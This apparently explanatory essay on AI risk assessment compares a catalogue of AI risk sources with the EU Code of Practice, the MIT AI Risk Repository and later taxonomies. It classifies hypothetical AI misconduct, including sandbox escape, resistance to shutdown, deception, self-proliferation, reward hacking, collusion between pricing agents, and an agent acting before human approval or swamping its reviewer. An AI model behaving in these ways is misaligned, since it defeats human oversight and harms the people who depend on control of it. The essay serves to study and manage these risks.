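The closest official counterpart to these entries is the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Independent experts drafted this voluntary code, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. According to the Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI can follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act. The chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Its chairs assumed this would cover about 5 to 15 providers, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

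CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that these providers must always assess four specified risks and any other systemic risks they identify. The catalogue has entries on all four, but covers some more fully than others.

| Risk specified in the code | Main entries in the catalogue | What the code adds |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN attacks or accidents | Weapons, drug-discovery models, access to dual-use technology | Accidents |
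| Cyber offence | Finding software flaws, amplified attacks, spear phishing | Little |
| Harmful manipulation | Persuasion, influence campaigns, personalised disinformation | The targeting of high-stakes decision-makers |
| Loss of control | Wrong goals, deception, situational awareness, self-proliferation, leaving a sandbox | Resistance to goal modification, power-seeking, self-improvement, AI that creates or improves AI |

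The differences are greatest for loss of control. The code defines it as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, which clearly covers resistance to shutdown. Gradual loss of human influence fits less well, because the definition concerns control over a particular model, not over society. The closest match in the code is concentration of power, which the code gives as an example of a further risk to consider.

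The code also has its own list of 37 potential sources of systemic risk, and it defines such a source in almost the same words as the catalogue. The international standard ISO 31000 already contained similar wording, so the match doesn't show that the code's drafters used the catalogue.

The code's list has 14 capabilities (what a model can do), 10 propensities (what it tends to do) and 13 other factors, such as its access to tools and its number of users. Separating capabilities from propensities is an improvement on the catalogue, whose agency group mixes them. A model that can copy itself but never tries needs different precautions from one that does try, and evaluators have to test capability and propensity separately to tell the two apart. The list also includes automating AI research, collusion between AI systems and "lawlessness" (acting without reasonable regard for the law), none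 of which has an entry in the catalogue.

The catalogue covers faulty testing much more fully than the code does. The code addresses many of the same faults through quality requirements for evaluations, such as keeping test data out of training and respecting canary strings.

The catalogue also explains its terms better than the code does. The code lists "misalignment with human intent" as a propensity without explaining it. A provider that has to look for it could start with the catalogue's entries on specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation, which describe two ways it can arise. The provider would need another source for power-seeking or self-improvement.

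## Classifying a risk source and looking for what the list omits

After assessors find the relevant entries in the catalogue, they have to decide what to do about each one. The taxonomy in Appendix D of the paper can help. Gipiškis and colleagues offer it as an example for readers who want more structure than the catalogue's headings provide. They think it is mainly useful for suggesting measures, but assessors can also use it to look for risk sources that the catalogue omits.

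### Harms and dimensions

Gipiškis and his co-authors put harms and risk sources in separate parts of the taxonomy to keep effects apart from causes. They divide harms into direct harms, which result from an AI system's outputs or actions, and negative externalities, which are indirect. Direct harms include failures in critical infrastructure, hateful content, political disinformation and violations of privacy. Externalities include environmental damage from making and running AI hardware, the exploitation of workers who make it, and conflict between countries over AI.

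The separation of risk sources from harms isn't complete. The list of harms includes autonomous weapons, deepfakes and automated decision-making, which can all cause harm but can also exist without harming anyone.

For risk sources, the authors propose five dimensions, each of which amounts to a question:

- Intent: is the action behind the risk intentional, unintentional or partially intentional?
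- Entity: does a human trigger the risk, an AI system, or a combination of the two?
- Failure dynamics: is it an isolated failure or a system failure?
- Technical attributes: does the risk come from something the AI can do (a capability) or something it does badly (an inadequacy)?
- Stage: does the risk emerge before or after deployment?

The question about failure dynamics comes from Normal Accident Theory, which holds that complex systems can fail even when every part works. In an isolated failure, the harm corresponds to the fault, as when a model that produces falsehoods misinforms people. In a system failure, the harm comes from interactions between the parts.

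The paper's example of a system failure is the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010. Chin recounts that leading US share indices fell and recovered in less than half an hour, temporarily erasing almost $1 trillion in market value. Investigators found that a very large sell order, followed by selling from high-frequency trading algorithms, set off the fall. Each algorithm was working as intended, so testing each one alone would probably have found nothing wrong.

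The subdivisions of technical attributes include inherent capabilities, which belong to the model itself, and extrinsic capabilities, which depend on external tools. More training data and computing power increase the risks from inherent capabilities, while more powerful tools increase the risks from extrinsic ones.

The subdivisions of inadequacy depend on how the AI learned. For systems that learn from data, the subdivisions are poor data and poor training performance, such as low accuracy. For reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, they are badly designed rewards and poor training performance. The catalogue lists reward hacking (getting a high reward without doing what the designer wanted) under poor performance, although a badly designed reward is often the cause. Large language models usually go through both kinds of training, so an assessor may have to check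 both sets of subdivisions.

### Three entries classified

Gipiškis and colleagues don't classify the catalogue's own entries in this way. The table gives one reasonable set of answers for three of them.

| Dimension | Harmful fine-tuning of an open-weight model | Financial instability from similar models | AI system leaving a sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Intentional | Unintentional | Unclear |
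| Entity | Human | Combination | AI |
| Failure dynamics | Isolated | System | Isolated |
| Technical attributes | Capability (inherent) | Unclear | Capability (inherent or extrinsic) |
| Stage | Post-deployment | Post-deployment | Pre-deployment, if it happens during testing |

The authors suggest acceptable use policies to counter intentional misuse and, for riskier models, "know your customer" checks, in which a provider verifies who its users are. These measures would do little once the weights are public. The authors also suggest gradual release, which is more promising. A developer could first offer the model through its own service, watch how people use it, and then decide whether to publish the weights. None of the five questions covers whether the weights are public, although this largely determines which measures can work.

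The stage is debatable too. An attacker fine-tunes the model after its developer has released it, but before putting the altered version to use.

In the financial example, people chose the similar models and the trading systems make the trades, so "combination" seems the best answer for entity. The question about technical attributes has no good answer, because each system may be working as intended. The catalogue has no measures under its financial heading, but for system failures Gipiškis and co-authors stress monitoring for unexpected risks, which would be useful here too. A single firm sees only its own trades, so an exchange or a financial regulator would have to do much of this monitoring.

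A sandbox escape is hard to classify by intent, because the developer doesn't want the system to leave, but the system may be pursuing a goal that leaving would serve. Classifying it by what triggers the risk and when is more helpful. Gipiškis and co-authors suggest human oversight where an AI system triggers the risk, and a risk assessment before deployment. But a system can leave a sandbox during that assessment, so the assessor also has to make the test itself safe.

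Whether the capability is inherent or extrinsic also matters, because a stronger sandbox does little to stop a system from misusing a tool its operators gave it.

### Searching the empty combinations

Intent and entity have three values each and the other three dimensions have two, which makes 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 72 possible combinations. Suppose an assessor classifies the whole catalogue and finds nothing under the combination of intentional, AI, system failure, capability and post-deployment. The assessor can then work out what such a risk source would involve, which is several AI systems, none of them faulty, that knowingly produce a harmful result together.

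One answer is collusion, for example between shops' pricing agents that learn to keep prices high. Slattery and colleagues include collusion in the MIT AI Risk Repository and note that AI systems in a market may learn to collude because it is the most rewarding strategy. The catalogue has no entry on collusion, so this search would have found an omission.

Some combinations may have no entries for a good reason. A system under development often has few other systems to interact with, so system failures are probably rare before deployment.

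A bigger limitation is that the method can't reveal a gap in a combination that already contains an entry. With 109 risk sources and 72 combinations, many entries have to share a combination. The catalogue also lacks an entry on resistance to shutdown, but such an entry could easily get the same five answers as the one on leaving a sandbox. An assessor who looked only for empty combinations would then miss the gap.

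The method also depends on being able to classify each source clearly. Gipiškis and colleagues intend exactly one value in each dimension to apply to any source. They admit that the boundary between capability and inadequacy is sometimes unclear. When an AI generates falsehoods, for example, one could call this a capability for writing fiction or an inadequacy at telling the truth.

This exception is awkward because false statements are among the most familiar failings of language models. The choice also affects the remedy, since treating the falsehoods as an inadequacy suggests better training, while treating them as a capability suggests limits on how people may use the model. An assessor could record both answers and consider both remedies, though the classification would then be less tidy.

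The values aren't exhaustive either. An auditor's conflict of interest is a risk source in the catalogue, but it is neither a capability nor an inadequacy of an AI system. In the entry on the traffic camera, the weather triggers the risk, and weather is neither human nor AI. Adding the value "other" would solve this.

### Comparison with the MIT AI Risk Repository

The MIT repository does have an "other" value. Its causal taxonomy has three dimensions:

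- Entity: human, AI or other.
- Intent: intentional, unintentional or other.
- Timing: pre-deployment, post-deployment or other.

"Other" covers risks that are ambiguous or fit several values. In the 2025 version of their paper, Slattery and colleagues used it for 20% of risks under entity, 25% under timing and 31% under intent. Some of these risks would fit "combination" or "partially intentional" in Appendix D, but the figures suggest that assessors without an "other" value would often have to guess. The repository also defines an intentional risk as an expected outcome of pursuing a goal. This definition can apply to an AI system as well as a person, which would help with the sandbox example.

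A separate domain taxonomy sorts risks by subject into seven domains, such as misinformation, and 24 subdomains. The largest domain in the 2025 version, with 26% of the risks, was AI system safety, failures and limitations. Gipiškis and colleagues criticise this domain for listing causes among effects, but Slattery and colleagues say that their domains cover both hazards and harms, so the mixture is deliberate. It is more useful for looking up a subject than for tracing a cause.

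The repository's strength is its documented method. Slattery and colleagues searched academic databases for published classifications of AI risk and retrieved 17,288 articles. They screened 7,945 of these, using machine learning to decide which to read first, and assessed 91 full texts. Their first version drew on 43 documents, including some found through citations or expert suggestions. They copied out each risk as its original authors had presented it, with quotations and page numbers. One person coded each risk, discussing it with the team when necessary, so a second coder might have coded some risks differently.

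The database has grown from about 770 risk categories in August 2024 to more than 1,700, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025).

The repository added the catalogue in April 2025. The repository's public spreadsheet lists the codes for individual entries, and Slattery and colleagues summarise them by document. The catalogue's entries cover every value in the causal taxonomy and all seven domains. They cover 20 of the 24 subdomains, more than any other document. The printed total is 19, apparently because the totals leave out a recently added subdomain on risks from interacting AI systems. Another document marked only in that subdomain has a total of zero.

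This comparison is a quicker way to look for omissions than working through 72 combinations. The catalogue has no mark in four subdomains: unequal performance across groups, pollution of the information ecosystem, the economic and cultural devaluation of human effort, and AI welfare.

These blanks need checking, because coders assign each risk to only one subdomain. The catalogue has a heading on bias and an entry on declining trust in the media, which come close to the first two subjects. AI welfare concerns possible harm to AI systems, which the catalogue's definition of harm doesn't cover. The devaluation of human effort, as when AI-generated work disrupts creative industries, looks like the clearest omission. A mark shows only that the catalogue has at least one entry on a subject, which may not be enough to cover it.

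### From hazard to harm

Chin revised the dimensions of Appendix D in 2025. The new scheme keeps intent and entity, renames technical attributes "competency" and drops stage. It splits failure dynamics into polarity (whether one agent or several cause the harm) and linearity (whether the causes form a simple chain or involve feedback and unforeseen interactions). It also adds reach (whether the harm extends to outsiders) and order (whether the harm is a direct effect or a consequence of an earlier one).

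The new dimensions suit the financial example better because it is a multi-agent, non-linear risk. For multi-agent risks, Chin suggests mapping the interactions between the agents. But the seven dimensions allow 192 combinations, which makes an exhaustive search harder.

Chin applies the scheme to six catastrophic risks. Nine of the 42 answers in the summary table are "variable" because no single value fits. Chin classifies gradual loss of control as "competent" for competency and "first-order" for order in the table, but calls both "variable" in the text. If one author can classify the same risk in two ways, different assessors will probably disagree quite often. Chin acknowledges that the choice of dimensions is subjective.

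The paper's other addition is more useful for finding omissions. For each risk, Chin sets out a pathway from a hazard through an event to its consequences. The pathway for gradual loss of control covers a subject on which the catalogue has no entry of its own, and draws on a published scenario in which AI comes to dominate the economy:

1. Developers build AI systems that can do many kinds of work. This is the hazard.
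2. Organisations adopt these systems widely.
3. The systems displace people from their jobs. This is the event.
4. People can no longer afford what they need to survive, and they lose their autonomy. This is the consequence.

An assessor can ask what must be true for each step to lead to the next. Organisations might replace their staff because competitors have done so and cut their costs. People who lose their jobs become destitute only if they have nothing else to live on, such as savings or state support. Competitive pressure and weak income support are risk sources, and nobody would find either by inspecting a model.

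The pathway also shows where measures could work. Capable AI is largely desirable, so Chin thinks most measures have to come later in the pathway, in managing how society adopts AI and in meeting people's needs. Governments are much better placed to do this than model providers.

Chin stresses that each pathway is only one scenario, and assigns no probabilities. People could also lose control without mass unemployment, for example if institutions gradually handed decisions to AI. The format works best when a distinct event triggers the harm. Environmental harm builds up continuously, so Chin finds no single event that triggers it. Almost anything could trigger a war between countries racing to develop AI.

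### Beyond the checklist

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) examines each stage of risk management for the most capable general-purpose systems. Gipiškis, Gil, Holtman, Chin and Slattery are among its co-authors, though not all of them necessarily endorse every point. The paper cites earlier work by Koessler and Schuett, who recommend taxonomies because these reduce blind spots and give people a shared understanding of the risks. Koessler and Schuett also warn that, without empirical data, a taxonomy can seem more complete than it is.

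The warning applies to the catalogue too, since an assessor who has considered all 109 sources may think the assessment is complete. Gipiškis and colleagues call their list a starting point. They note that practitioners usually combine several methods, including consulting specialists who can relate a new situation to the literature and to past incidents.

Ziosi and colleagues describe some techniques that other industries use, including the hazard and operability study. In this kind of study, a team can find risks without an existing list by applying guidewords such as "no", "less" and "more" to one feature of a system. Suppose the feature is human approval of an AI agent's actions. For "no", the team might consider that the agent could act before anyone has replied. For "less", the reviewer might see only a summary, and for "more", the agent might send so many requests that the reviewer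 stops reading them.

Another technique, the fishbone diagram, starts from an event and works back to its possible causes. It is poorly suited to non-linear interactions, such as competition between developers. These methods generally suit systems with clear boundaries and predictable behaviour, both of which general-purpose AI lacks.

Databases of past AI incidents can also suggest what to look for. But many rely on voluntary reports, so they over-represent events that attracted publicity, and they can't include a kind of failure that hasn't happened yet.

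Ziosi and colleagues also find that many companies' safety frameworks focus more on what a model can do and tends to do than on affordances (the opportunities that a system's setup gives it, such as access to tools) and the context of deployment. Appendix D partly shares this weakness. Extrinsic capabilities cover tools, but no dimension covers who the users are or how closely people supervise the system. Assessors would have to add questions about users and supervision for each deployment.

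The paper lists among its open problems how to identify unknown risks and risks that arise from complex interactions. In the meantime, Ziosi and colleagues advise organisations to keep a risk register that records how they identified their risks, what they assumed, and what has changed since. A team that used the catalogue could note which version it read and which other methods it tried. A later reviewer could then see, for instance, that the team relied only on the 2024 list and never considered collusion.
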